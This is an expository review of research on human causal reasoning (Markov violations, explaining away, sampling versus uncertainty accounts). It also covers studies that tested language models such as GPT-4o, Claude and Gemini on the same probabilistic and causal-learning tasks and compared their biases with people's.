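In *Testing a Process Model of Causal Reasoning With Inhibitory Causal Links*, Rehder and Davis (2021) taught 72 students common-cause networks in which each link either promoted or prevented its effect. A student might read that low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high retirement savings. The states that fit this description are low rates and small deficits without high savings, or high savings without the other two. A short sampling run that starts from either state makes the two effects seem to exclude each other, so the Markov violation should change direction.

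When the cause was present and both links were promoting, students rated one effect at 72.5 out of 100 if the other effect was absent and 90.0 if it was present. With one promoting and one preventing link, the presence of the other effect lowered the rating. With two preventing links, the violation returned to its usual direction, though it looked smaller. Rehder reports that the 2024 experiments found the same reversal in chains and common-effect networks.

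The results from the mixed networks count against the simplest associative explanation. In *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, Rehder (2014) found that people often treat the presence of one variable as a sign that the others are present too, a habit described by the "rich-get-richer" principle. A substantial minority ignored the direction of the arrows altogether. But under the rich-get-richer principle, a present variable should always raise belief in the others, and in the mixed networks it lowered that belief. To produce this result, an associative reasoner would at least have to keep track of which links promote and which prevent.

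Rehder then used a four-variable experiment to test a network with no good starting point. One cause acted on a final effect through two intermediate variables. When one of the last two links was preventive, the first cause pushed the final effect up by one route and down by the other. No state of the four variables fits all four links, so people should have no preferred starting point, and the violation should vanish. It shrank to about a quarter of its size, whichever of the two links was preventive. A difference that large between the groups would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000.

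The model fits from this experiment are weaker evidence than the prediction. In the groups with a preventive link, a sampler with random starts beat one with the usual starts by only 0.3 on the AIC, and the exact calculation did slightly better than both. The usual starts could also account for the answers if students had taken about twice as many samples (32 to 36 instead of 16 or 17), perhaps because the odd link made them think harder. But then a preventive link should also have shrunk the violation in the common-cause network, and it reversed the violation there.

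### Variability and time pressure

Because each question starts a new run, the sampler predicts that one person will give different answers to equivalent questions, which an exact calculation does not predict. Kolvoort, Davis and colleagues compared repeated answers, and their results support the sampler's prediction. Davis and Rehder had already found that answers also vary across people. In data from Rottman and Hastie's longer 2016 article, 95 percent of the answers to one simple question lay between .19 and .96. When Davis and Rehder ran the sampler 100,000 times, they got a comparable spread, along with the cluster of answers at exactly .50 that appears in the human data. The sampler gives .50 when a run never reaches the states that the question is about.

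The sampler has done worst at predicting the effects of time pressure. It predicts that someone in a hurry should take fewer samples and make larger errors. In the pharmacy's case, cutting the run from 12 samples to 4 would nearly triple the false link between the causes, from 12 points to 34. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* describes an experiment in which people answered the same questions with deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. Shorter deadlines made them less accurate, with an average error of 14.5 points at 6 seconds and 12.6 at 20, but the extra error came from answers drifting toward 50 percent. Markov violations and failures to explain away stayed the same size, and an online replication gave the same result.

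The researchers excluded 15 of 41 people in the first experiment and 20 of 37 in the second because their answers were too far off, so the result comes from 43 people who did fairly well. Even so, Bayesian tests favored no effect of the deadline by more than 100 to 1 for violations in chains and common-cause networks in the first experiment, and by 11 to 1 for explaining away. The sampling model could still fit the data if people stop after a few samples however long they have, but it would then lose one of the predictions that distinguish it from a mere description of the errors.

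### Correct reasoning about a different network

The other explanation is that people's answers fit the problem as they understand it. Take the house in which a power cut puts out the lights and stops the router. Suppose it has a backup generator that starts in half of all power cuts and then keeps everything running. Someone who knows about the cut should think there is a one-half chance that the router is off. If they then see that the lights are out, they can be certain that the router is off too, because the generator did not start. The lights are therefore evidence about the router even for someone who already knows about their common cause, the power cut.

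This looks like a failure of the Markov condition, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright used such cases to argue against it. Daniel Hausman and James Woodward replied that the network in these cases is incomplete. Once the generator is added, the condition holds, because anyone who knows about both the cut and the generator learns nothing about the router from the lights. Mayrhofer and Waldmann (2015), in *Agents and causes*, recount this defense and offer a computational model of human judgment in which the visible variables violate the condition, but only until the hidden ones are included.

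If a missing variable can excuse any violation, observations alone cannot refute the condition, and the condition becomes a rule for drawing networks properly. Psychologists who use this defense need separate evidence that people have the missing variable in mind.

Park and Sloman looked for such evidence by varying whether two causal links seemed to share a mechanism. *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning* (Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau, 2023) describes one of their tasks, in which colored lines connected the parts of a machine. Lines of one color suggested a single mechanism, and lines of two colors suggested two. Markov violations were larger with one color, a difference the sampler does not predict because nothing in it depends on the color of the lines. The larger violations are reasonable, since whatever disables one link in a shared mechanism is likely to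 disable the other.

Marchant and colleagues' own explanation assumes only that people have some doubt about the experimenter's diagram, not that they imagine a hidden variable. In their model, a person gives the diagram a .59 probability of being right and otherwise supposes that the variables are unrelated, each present half the time. In a chain, seeing the first two variables present together is then evidence that the links are real, which makes the third more likely. The person therefore violates screening off while still following the laws of probability.

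With one adjustable number, the model fitted 40 of the 43 people from the time-pressure experiments better than the exact calculation did. Its typical error over 81 kinds of question was 5 points, against 11 for the exact calculation. The model also explains why answers drift toward 50 percent, and it does not predict larger violations under a deadline.

The model does less well with the common-effect network. The correct explaining-away score was .40 and the model predicts .15, but these participants scored slightly below zero. The participants also treated the two causes as related when the effect was unknown, which the model does not predict. Each cause was present half the time under both the diagram and the alternative, and the causes were independent under both, so uncertainty about which is right cannot make them related.

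### Whether the errors are errors

Hidden causes can explain almost any single result. A shared cause, such as the pharmacy's budget cuts, would link the two causes of an outage and weaken explaining away. Hidden causes can also explain the reversal in mixed networks, because a factor that disables both a promoting link and a preventing link makes one effect disappear and the other appear.

A shared disabling factor cannot explain a violation when the common cause is absent, just as a generator makes no difference on a night without a power cut. Rehder and Davis's students made that error too. With two promoting links and the cause absent, they rated one effect at 17.5 when the other was absent and 38.8 when it was present. To justify this, they would have to imagine a second hidden cause that produces both effects by itself.

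Rehder's four-variable experiment is even harder for this side to explain. The preventive link was between an intermediate variable and the final effect. It did not change the links from the first cause to the two intermediate variables, and the students did not know the state of the final effect. Any hidden factor behind those first two links, or any doubt about them, should therefore have produced the same violation in every group. But the violation nearly disappeared in the groups with a preventive link, as only the sampler predicted.

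Davis and Rehder object more generally that hidden-cause explanations need a new assumption for each network. They also note that errors persist when experimenters balance the materials so that people's real-world beliefs cancel out, or simply call the variables "A" and "B". But such beliefs could also explain some of their own evidence. In two experiments by Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), people learned that an outside intervention, such as a doctor's inoculation, had set the level of a substance in a patient's body. They should then have stopped treating that level as evidence about its usual causes. They mostly did, but still treated it as weak evidence. The sampler reproduces this result, but Davis and Rehder acknowledge that the sensible belief that an inoculation does not always work would also produce it.

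Both accounts treat people's reasoning as sensible. Davis and Rehder argue that the answers are wrong but come from a method that uses limited memory well and would reach the right answer if it ran longer. Marchant and colleagues argue that many of the answers are right, given reasonable doubts about what the experimenter said. They see their account as complementing the others, and the evidence favors some combination, since Davis and Rehder's sampler cannot explain the effect of mechanism and doubt cannot explain the disappearance.

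The two views suggest different remedies. If doubt about the diagram causes the errors, a clear instruction should help, but Rottman and Hastie told their participants to assume that no other variables mattered and still found both errors. Participants may not have believed the instruction. The second time-pressure experiment allows an indirect check because participants reported how confident they were in each answer. They were less confident in answers near 50 percent, but lower confidence did not go with larger Markov violations or weaker explaining away, and in one comparison the violation was larger when people were more confident. Confidence in an answer is not the same as trust in the diagram, but if doubt about the diagram were the main source of these errors, they would most likely appear in the least confident answers.

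## The same questions put to language models

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might repeat people's errors about causes. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* by giving four models the questions that Rehder and Waldmann's 48 description-only participants had answered. Members of the same group later gave the questions to more than 20 models. Most of those models avoided both errors, but they made less allowance than people did for causes that the prompt didn't mention.

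### Eleven questions about two causes

All the questions concern a common-effect network, in which two causes share one effect. In the version about societies, for example, high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high socioeconomic mobility. Each question gives the state of some variables and asks how likely another is, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Asked about | Given | Questions | Correct pattern |
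|---|---|---|---|
| The effect | Neither, one or both causes present | 3 | More likely with more causes |
| One cause | Other cause present or absent, effect unknown | 2 | No difference |
| One cause | Effect present; other cause present, unknown or absent | 3 | Least likely with the other cause present, most likely with it absent |
| One cause | Effect absent; other cause present, unknown or absent | 3 | Low, and the same all three times under the noisy-OR |

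The descriptions give no priors, causal strengths or background rate, so researchers can check the pattern of the answers but not the individual numbers. CLadder, a test that Jin and colleagues published in 2023, supplies every number, and each question has one correct answer. But Dettki, Lake and colleagues point out that its questions require college-level statistics, which makes them a poor basis for comparing models with people. Leaving the numbers out also shows what a model assumes when it isn't given them.

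The procedure for models differed from the one for students. The students studied the material and took a test on it, then answered each question by moving a slider that started at 50, with a diagram of the network on the screen. For models, each question came in a separate prompt that contained all the background but no diagram, and the reply had to be a number only. A model therefore could not use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, as a student could. The researchers used three subject areas with four versions of each, and set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in their answers, to zero.

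### One study with two sets of results

The study appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and Dettki, Lake and colleagues published a revised version in that year's proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. Both versions cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini Pro model, which the published paper identifies as Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two versions report quite different results.

In the preprint, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 linked the two causes even more strongly than the students did. They failed to explain away, since with the effect present, they rated one cause as more likely when the other was present too. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more than the students. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o treated each as slight evidence against the other.

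In the published paper, only GPT-3.5 linked the causes. The other three models rated a cause at about 50 whether the other was present or absent, but they were less consistent at explaining away. The paper splits this into two conditions. Confirming one cause should lower the rating of the other (explaining away proper), and ruling one out should raise it (augmentation). Gemini clearly met the first condition but raised its rating by less than 2 points when a cause was ruled out. GPT-4o and Claude showed strong augmentation, but when a cause was confirmed, GPT-4o lowered its rating of the other only slightly and Claude raised it, as did GPT-3.5. The researchers concluded that no model fully met both conditions.

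The two versions also disagree about which model's answers were most like people's, and about how well the mutation sampler, which judges from a short run of imagined cases, describes the models:

| | Correlation with people, preprint | Correlation with people, published | Fitted samples, preprint | Fitted samples, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | .37 | .76 | 2.9 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .63 | .68 | 4.3 | 43.9 |
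| GPT-4o | .63 | .66 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | .46 | .39 | 2.2 | 37.9 |
| People | | | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Short sampler runs produce the human errors, and the preprint's fitted run lengths of 2 to 5 put the models in the same range as the students. The sampler fitted three of the four models better than an exact calculation did, and the researchers concluded that the associative bias often sways models too. In the published version, the fitted lengths were 26 to 44, long enough that a run's starting point hardly matters, and the sampler improved the fit only for GPT-3.5. The researchers then concluded that the models were less susceptible to the bias than people.

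GPT-3.5's long run does not mean that it reasoned well. The fit reached a length of 37.9 by setting the causes' average strength slightly below zero, as if they tended to prevent their effect, and its average error rose from 15.4 to 16.4 points.

The wording of the prompts changed between the versions. In the preprint's example, the alternative to high urbanization is "low" urbanization, and a sentence explains each causal link (for example, big cities offer opportunities for financial and social improvement). In the published example, the alternative is "normal" urbanization, and the prompt defines each variable but does not explain the links. The published paper gives no reason for these changes.

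Several things changed between the two versions, so comparing them can't show which change mattered. The Gemini model may also have been a different release. But GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have the same names in both versions, and Claude went from explaining away more than the students did to raising its rating when it should have lowered it. The wording probably accounts for some of that shift, so results from one wording are weak evidence about how a model handles common-effect networks in general.

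A conclusion about background knowledge also changed between the preprint and the published version. In the preprint, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least .45 for every model and by only .12 for the average student. The researchers took this as a sign that the models used background knowledge of economics, weather and society instead of treating the causes abstractly. In the published version, the models other than GPT-3.5 were no more likely than people to give the two causes different strengths.

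### More models and a combined score

*Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a workshop paper from December, extended the test to more than 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The results cover 30 model settings because Dettki ran the GPT-5 family at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Of the 30, 27 explained away, and 24 did so more than people did. When they answered directly, eight showed Markov violations, which the paper defines as a difference of more than 5 points between the two questions about independence.

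This is compatible with the finding that no model met both conditions, because the later work measures something different. Its explaining-away score compares only the ratings with the other cause absent and present, and leaves out the rating with the other cause unknown. A positive score therefore doesn't show that a model lowers its rating of one cause when told that another is present. Suppose a model rates a cause at 60 when told only that the effect occurred, 65 when the other cause is confirmed and 95 when the other cause is ruled out. Its score is a positive .30, although confirming the other cause raised its rating when it should have lowered it. Claude 3 Opus had a pattern of this kind in the published 2025 paper.

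People's explaining-away score is also uncertain. The workshop paper gives it as −0.00 in one place and .09 in another, while the thesis it is based on, Dettki's *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models* (2025), gives .099. Dettki cannot have used zero for the comparison, because all 27 settings with positive scores would then have beaten people, not 24. The total number of settings may also be off by one. A ranking in the thesis has 30 entries, but one is the group of students and only 29 are model settings, 24 of which rank above the students.

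The five settings below the students in that ranking were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano at minimal effort, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are mostly small models. Age alone doesn't explain the result, because GPT-5 nano, released in August 2025, is one of the newest models in the test.

The slider could explain part of the gap between models and people. In the published 2025 study, the students' average answers spanned 66 points and GPT-4o's spanned 95. The researchers suggest that the slider, which started at 50, may have kept the students near the middle. But the effect on the explaining-away score is small, since stretching the students' answers to GPT-4o's range would raise a score of .10 only to about .14.

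### Rule-following and unlisted causes

A more serious problem is that the prompts don't give the background rate. A model may therefore score higher than people either because it draws better inferences or because it assumes fewer other causes are at work. To tell which, researchers have to estimate what each model assumes.

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) did this in a study first titled *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* and later *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* They fitted the noisy-OR to each model's eleven answers, looking for the background rate, causal strengths and prior that reproduced them best. From these they calculated a measure of rule-following:

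rule-following = (m1 + m2) / 2 − b

The paper's "background-adjusted causal strength" is the average causal strength minus the background rate. It reaches 1 when each listed cause always produces the effect and nothing else does. It falls below zero when the effect seems more likely to arise from unlisted causes than from a listed cause acting alone.

Most models scored higher than people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored close to 1 in every condition, as would be right if the listed causes were sufficient and there were almost no others. A smaller group scored lower than people when answering directly.

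Dettki's thesis gives the fitted values for direct answers to the original questions. The last column below shows the explaining-away score that each model or group should have had on its own assumptions, calculated by applying the noisy-OR to those values, including the fitted priors.

| | Background rate | Average causal strength | Rule-following | Explaining-away score implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
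| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .00 | .98 | .98 | .51 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | .03 | .88 | .85 | .48 |
| o3 | .11 | .84 | .74 | .39 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | .19 | .74 | .56 | .28 |
| People | .24 | .63 | .39 | .19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .61 | .44 | −.18 | .02 |

(The text of the thesis puts people's rule-following at about .45, but the fitted values give .39.)

Much of the difference in explaining away therefore comes from the different assumptions the models and the students made. The students seem to have allowed for unlisted causes, and someone who does that should explain away less than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the students explained away even less than their own assumptions imply, scoring about .10 when the fit implies .19. The comparison is rough because the fit uses all eleven answers, so it is partly fitted to the weak explaining away itself.

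GPT-3.5 Turbo's low explaining-away score is consistent with its background rate of .61, at which it should hardly explain away at all. Its clear error is linking the causes, which no background rate can justify. For the same reason, the models' better record on independence is stronger evidence of good reasoning than their higher explaining-away scores.

It is less clear whether the models are wrong to neglect unlisted causes. Dettki acknowledges, as do Dettki, Wu and Rehder, that the prompts do not instruct the models either to consider or to ignore such causes. A model that uses only the listed causes may be treating the prompt as a textbook exercise, where doing so would be correct. Dettki also notes that a low background rate is not always best, because some tasks call for uncertainty about unobserved causes. The fitted values imply that, once one of the two causes is ruled out, Gemini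 2.5 Pro would give the other a probability above .99, while people would give it .77.

The slider may also account for part of the students' apparent openness to unlisted causes. The fitted background rate depends heavily on how likely people rate the effect when both causes are absent. A student who was merely reluctant to use the end of the scale, and so moved the slider only part of the way from 50 toward 0, would appear to believe in unlisted causes.

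The measure also combines two assumptions. A reasoner who thinks the listed causes are weak but complete (strength .40, background rate 0) scores .40, and so does one who thinks they are strong but far from complete (strength .80, background rate .40). These two reasoners would disagree about whether the effect could occur with neither cause present. The scores of the models near 1 are not ambiguous in this way, because a score that high requires both strong causes and a low background rate.

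### Meaningless names, irrelevant text and written reasoning

Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested models in eight conditions that combined three changes to the prompt: replacing the real variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig", inserting irrelevant text, and asking for chain-of-thought, in which the model reasons step by step before giving its number.

A model that links interest rates and trade deficits could be using knowledge of the economy, but such knowledge can't explain a link between two random strings. Most models reasoned much the same way after the names were replaced, although a few changed noticeably. GPT-3.5 Turbo linked the causes in every condition that Dettki's thesis reports for it, including those with random strings.

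Two doubts remain about this test. The prompts state that each cause can bring about the effect independently, but this does not strictly rule out that the causes tend to occur together. Dettki also cautions that companies may have trained some models on puzzles with nonsense names, which would make good performance on such puzzles weaker evidence of general ability.

Adding irrelevant text to the prompts worsened the answers more. In one version, a sentence about interest rates and retirement savings follows an explanation of how ozone lowers humidity. In another, the extra text is the mock Latin that designers use as filler. These additions made the answers less consistent and produced more Markov violations, though still fewer than people commit without any distraction. Models also tended to allow more for causes the prompt didn't list. For example, when GPT-4 answered directly, its fitted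 background rate rose from .01 to .28.

Nobody has tested people with the irrelevant text or the meaningless names, so the studies can't show whether people would cope better than the models. The distractions were also mild compared with those in real work, since even the longest prompts averaged only about 530 tokens, or about a page of text.

Chain-of-thought protected several models from the irrelevant text. Claude Sonnet 4 is a clear case in the fitted values from the thesis:

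| Claude Sonnet 4's rule-following | Original text | With irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | .75 | .48 |
| Chain-of-thought | .51 | .50 |

With chain-of-thought, the irrelevant sentences made almost no difference. But the table also shows that chain-of-thought lowered the model's rule-following on the original text by about as much as the irrelevant sentences did without it. Chain-of-thought made the answers more stable here, but it did not make the model adhere more strictly to the listed causes.

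Reasoning before answering often improved both weaker models' correlation with people's answers and their rule-following. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation was .34 when it replied directly and .85 when it reasoned first, and its rule-following rose from −.13 to .57. The highest correlation any model reached with direct answers was also .85. Models that avoid both errors reach the same figure, so it isn't evidence of human-like errors. A high correlation mainly requires putting the eleven questions in roughly the right order, and people get most of that order right.

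Dettki measured consistency by fitting the noisy-OR to ten of the questions and predicting the answer to the eleventh, repeating this for each question in turn. A score of 1 means perfect prediction. In the workshop paper, chain-of-thought raised the median score only from .933 to .941, but raised the lowest from .277 to .692. The students scored .937, so most models had little room to improve. A model that always overestimates the background rate can still score 1, so a high score doesn't show that a model's answers are accurate.

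In the thesis, GPT-5 nano's rule-following for direct answers rose with reasoning effort, from −.25 at minimal effort to .51 at low, .74 at medium and .83 at high. With little or no reasoning it was among the worst performers, but with more it passed several larger models, so small size alone doesn't prevent a model from following the stated rules.

More reasoning did not always lead to stricter rule-following, however. When Dettki asked GPT-5 at medium effort to write out its reasoning, its rule-following fell from .85 to .45, close to the students' level. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from .98 to .88. Chain-of-thought also slightly reduced explaining away in GPT-4o and o3-mini, which need not be a mistake if they had begun to allow for more unlisted causes. It also worsened Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violations, which are mistakes whatever background rate one assumes. Dettki suggests studying the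 written explanations to learn whether and how models take unlisted causes into account. This could show whether GPT-5 names other possible causes or only becomes less certain.

The strongest models changed little under any of these conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the rules closely, showed strong explaining away and treated the causes as independent in all eight. Dettki takes this as evidence that it performs real causal calculations on these tasks instead of matching surface patterns. The consistency rules out a simple dependence on familiar economic or social facts, but the model may still have learned a general template for problems with two causes and one effect, which would also work with random names.

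### Other networks and later tests

The studies cover only common-effect networks, so they can't test screening off, which requires a chain or a common-cause network. People make consistent errors there too. Some evidence suggests that models share a different human bias in chains and common-cause networks. Dettki, Lake and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Keshmirian and colleagues in which people judged the same causal link to be stronger in a chain than in a common-cause network or on its own. Models showed the same pattern if the temperature was high enough. This doesn't contradict the results for common-effect networks, because the 2024 study asked about the strength of a link rather than the probability of a cause.

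The newest models in these studies date from August 2025, and their makers have since released more capable ones. Two projects from 2026 tested related abilities, though neither used the eleven questions.

*CausalDriveBench* (September 2026) tests AI systems that interpret driving scenes, including some that also control a car. Some of its questions involve two causes of the same effect, which become informative about each other only once the effect is known. A language model graded the systems' reasoning, and every system it graded was weakest at recognizing when two such causes are informative about each other. According to the benchmark's analysis, a system can get some of these questions right by giving the more common of two possible answers. This could not happen with the eleven probability questions, where explaining away requires a difference between two ratings.

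*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (June 2026) tested people and models on simple, everyday causal problems. The models changed their answers in response to small changes in the prompt that should not have mattered, and people made the same kinds of mistakes. The researchers also found neurons in a model that seemed to carry out the pattern matching. When they interfered with these neurons, the model's answers became much less like people's. They conclude that both people and models match patterns when reasoning about everyday causes, but they don't claim that either is unable to reason more abstractly.

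These results are hard to reconcile with Gemini 2.5 Pro's steady performance unless the type of problem matters. The eleven questions state every causal link and include an instruction to assume that the world works that way, so a model can answer well by using only those links. In an everyday story, the reader has to decide which causes are relevant, so irrelevant details can more easily influence the answer.

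## Tests in which models judge evidence or run their own trials

People investigating real events often have to work out causes from records or by trying things and seeing what happens, and researchers have tested models on both tasks. Several models inferred effects from records that showed none. Many also missed rules that require two causes to act together, although GPT-5 has since found such rules more often than adults did.

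### Evidence in a two-by-two table

A contingency table counts how often an outcome occurs with and without a possible cause. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, give the example of a pill:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the pill | 40 | 60 |
| Did not take the pill | 40 | 60 |

The recovery rate in the table is the same with the pill (top row) as without it (bottom row), so the 40 recoveries in the top row are not evidence that the pill works. The usual measure of an effect, ΔP, is the recovery rate with the pill minus the rate without it, which here is .40 − .40 = 0. Causal strength, in the noisy-OR sense, is ΔP divided by the share of people who would not have recovered without the pill, so it is also zero. If 58 people had recovered with the pill, ΔP would be .18 and the causal strength would be .18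 / .60 = .30.

People often see causal effects in data that show none. The review *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a typical experiment in which 80 of 100 patients recovered with a medicine and 16 of 20 recovered without it. The recovery rate is 80 percent in both groups, yet the average participant infers that the medicine works. This illusion appears when some values of both the cause and the outcome are much more common than others, because people act as if common things go together.

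Carro and colleagues wrote 1,000 medical scenarios with no association between treatment and recovery. Each listed 20 to 100 patients and stated whether each one took a medicine and whether they recovered. Some scenarios used invented names for the medicine and illness, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", and some used placeholders, such as "Medicine Y" for "Disease X". Others used alternative treatments or established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever. Playing a doctor or a medical researcher, three models rated the treatment in each scenario ten times at a temperature of 1. The scale ran from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), and Carro and colleagues count only 0 as correct.

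| | Median rating | Mean rating | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.0 | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.0 | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The paper prints identical summary figures for temperatures of 0 and 1, so one set may be a copying error. But the figures at the models' default temperatures are similar.

### Whether zero was the right answer

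Zero is a harsh standard when samples are small. In the one scenario that Carro and colleagues print in full, 13 of 26 treated patients recovered, as did 3 of 6 untreated patients. Their summary gives a recovery rate of 80 percent for both groups, which does not match these counts. With only six untreated patients, a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in recovery rates extends roughly 40 percentage points on either side of zero.

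A doctor who assumes that the medicine can't do harm, but knows nothing else about either recovery rate, would have a best estimate of the benefit of about 15 percentage points after seeing these 32 patients. After seeing the 200 patients in the pill table, her estimate would be about 5 points. Small samples can therefore justify ratings somewhat above zero, but hardly a median of 50 or 76.

The scenarios also describe medical records, not a randomized trial. If doctors gave the medicine mainly to sicker patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which participants spontaneously assumed that untreated patients had stronger immunity or milder illness. Carro and colleagues asked for only a number, so it is unknown whether the models assumed anything similar.

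Knowledge of real drugs can't be the main reason for the high ratings. Paracetamol does reduce fever, which could justify a high rating, but the models rated the invented and placeholder medicines at least as highly. The prompts may have led the models to expect the medicines to work, since some included the claim that the medicine could potentially resolve the illness immediately.

The rating scale is another possible cause. *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* (2024) points out that a scale running from no relationship to a strong positive one leaves no room for negative ratings and puts the correct answer at one end, which people may avoid. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may also avoid extreme ratings. Lee, Chow and colleagues note that the standard task also assumes that people start with no beliefs about the cause and that a single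 rating captures what they have learned. The scale had no option for uncertainty, so a model that could not tell whether the medicine worked might have answered 50.

Some models may also have answered a different question by reporting the recovery rate for treated patients without comparing it with the rate for untreated patients. Half of the treated patients in the printed scenario recovered, so a model that did this would answer 50, which was Claude's median. That would still be a serious mistake, but it would not explain GPT-4o mini's much higher ratings.

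The paper's main statistical test does not help distinguish these explanations. It checks whether a model's ratings center on 0, and since no rating can fall below 0, even slight variation raises the average above 0. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the study also had no human comparison group and did not try chain-of-thought.

The same models did not always exaggerate causes more than people do. In an earlier version of the study, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) had the models write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about spurious correlations. When the models wrote as journalists, Claude implied a cause in 17.5 percent of headlines, Gemini in 28.9 percent and GPT-4o mini in 35.4 percent. Earlier research found such exaggeration in 22 percent of press releases written by people. The comparison is rough because the press releases covered other research, but it suggests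 that some of the high ratings on the medical task came from the number-only format.

### Newer models and unequal amounts of evidence

The three models date from 2024. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave related tasks to nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and to 100 people per task. In one task, respondents read 26 statements about members of one animal community and 13 about members of another, then chose a teammate from one of the communities. The share of favorable statements was the same for both (18 of 26 and 9 of 13). In another task, respondents chose which of two companies to invest in after reading 24 statements about one and 12 about the other, two thirds of them favorable for each company. In the last task, they rated how likely it was that certain events were connected, on a scale from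 1 to 7 with 4 meaning "uncertain".

| | Chose the community with fewer statements | Chose the company with fewer statements | Average rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Average of nine models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50 percent as the unbiased choice rate, which ignores the value of having more evidence. Suppose a reader starts as if they had already seen one favorable and one unfavorable statement about each community. Their estimate of the favorable share is then 19/28 = .68 for the community with more statements and 10/15 = .67 for the other. The difference is small, but a reader who has to choose should pick the community with more statements every time. A model that picks it in 88 percent of its answers has therefore not necessarily inferred a false link.

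In a control test, the community with more statements had a slightly lower favorable share (16 of 24 against 9 of 13), but GPT-5.2 still chose it 69 percent of the time. This looks more like an error, though whether it is one depends on what the reader expected beforehand. A reader who started with five imaginary favorable statements and five imaginary unfavorable ones for each community would still slightly favor the one with more statements, by .62 to .61. When both communities had 13 statements, GPT-5.2 chose the one with the higher favorable share 71 percent of the time, so it did use proportions when the amount of evidence was equal.

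The ratings of connection are harder to defend. The two stories described suspicious timing, such as a surge of emails before a decision about a promotion. When Mai and colleagues changed the stories so that the decisions came first, GPT-5.2's average rating fell from 6.24 to 2.55. When they added records showing that the events were connected, it rose to 6.98. The model's ratings therefore changed with the evidence, but it rated a suspicious coincidence almost as highly as a documented connection. Suspicious timing is some evidence, so the midpoint of 4 need not be the right rating, but people who read the original stories gave ratings much closer to 4.

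Chain-of-thought reduced the models' average rating of connection from about 24 percent above people's to 11 percent above.

### Causal strength inside a chain

Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues first reported in 2024, in *Chain Versus Common Cause*, that a causal link seems stronger inside a chain. They gave 323 people scenarios about causal links, such as loan defaults leading to inflation. Some participants also read that high interest rates cause the defaults, which makes a chain. Others read that the defaults have a second effect, which makes a common-cause network, and others read only about the one link. Everyone then judged how likely it was that more defaults lead to more inflation. The extra variable should make no difference, but people rated the link 7.5 points higher in the chain than by itself and 8.7 points higher than in the common-cause network.

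These differences were statistically significant, but a second analysis gave them little support. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference versus no difference, were .86 and .71. Values below 1 favor no difference, but these do so only slightly.

Keshmirian and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. They sampled 100 answers to each question at temperatures from 0 to 2. At low temperatures the models mostly showed little or no preference for the chain. Their answers were most like people's between 1.0 and 1.9, and too random at higher temperatures. The researchers conclude that the bias can be learned from language alone, since the models had learned from text and had never acted on the world.

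However, the models' overall averages only partly match the human pattern. The models rated the link at 67.6 in the chain, 64.9 in the common-cause network and 55.1 by itself. People rated it about the same in the last two cases, whereas the models rated it almost 10 points higher in the common-cause network than by itself. The models may have given higher ratings when a prompt mentioned more causal relations. All three models were available by 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

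### Finding out which causes must act together

Someone who can run trials doesn't have to rely on existing records. Developmental psychologists study this ability with the "blicket" test, in which a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an either-one rule, any blicket lights the machine, while under a both-needed rule, all the blickets must be on it together. Under the both-needed rule, confirming that one object is a blicket is no reason to rule out another, just as a grill needs both gas and an igniter to light.

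GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, turned the test into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. At each step, a model put one object on the machine or took one off, then read whether the light was on. After at most 32 steps, it had to say whether each object was a blicket.

With eight objects there are 2⁹ = 512 hypotheses, because each object may or may not be a blicket and either rule may apply. Each result can at best rule out half of them, so certainty takes at least nine results. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote a program that always chose the step expected to be most informative. It found the blickets every time, in an average of about 13 steps under the both-needed rule and 15 under the either-one rule, so the both-needed rule is no harder for an ideal investigator.

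The models, which included GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models and several smaller ones, did worse with eight objects than with four, and worse under the both-needed rule than under the either-one rule. Asking them to plan, reflect or reason step by step did not remove the difference.

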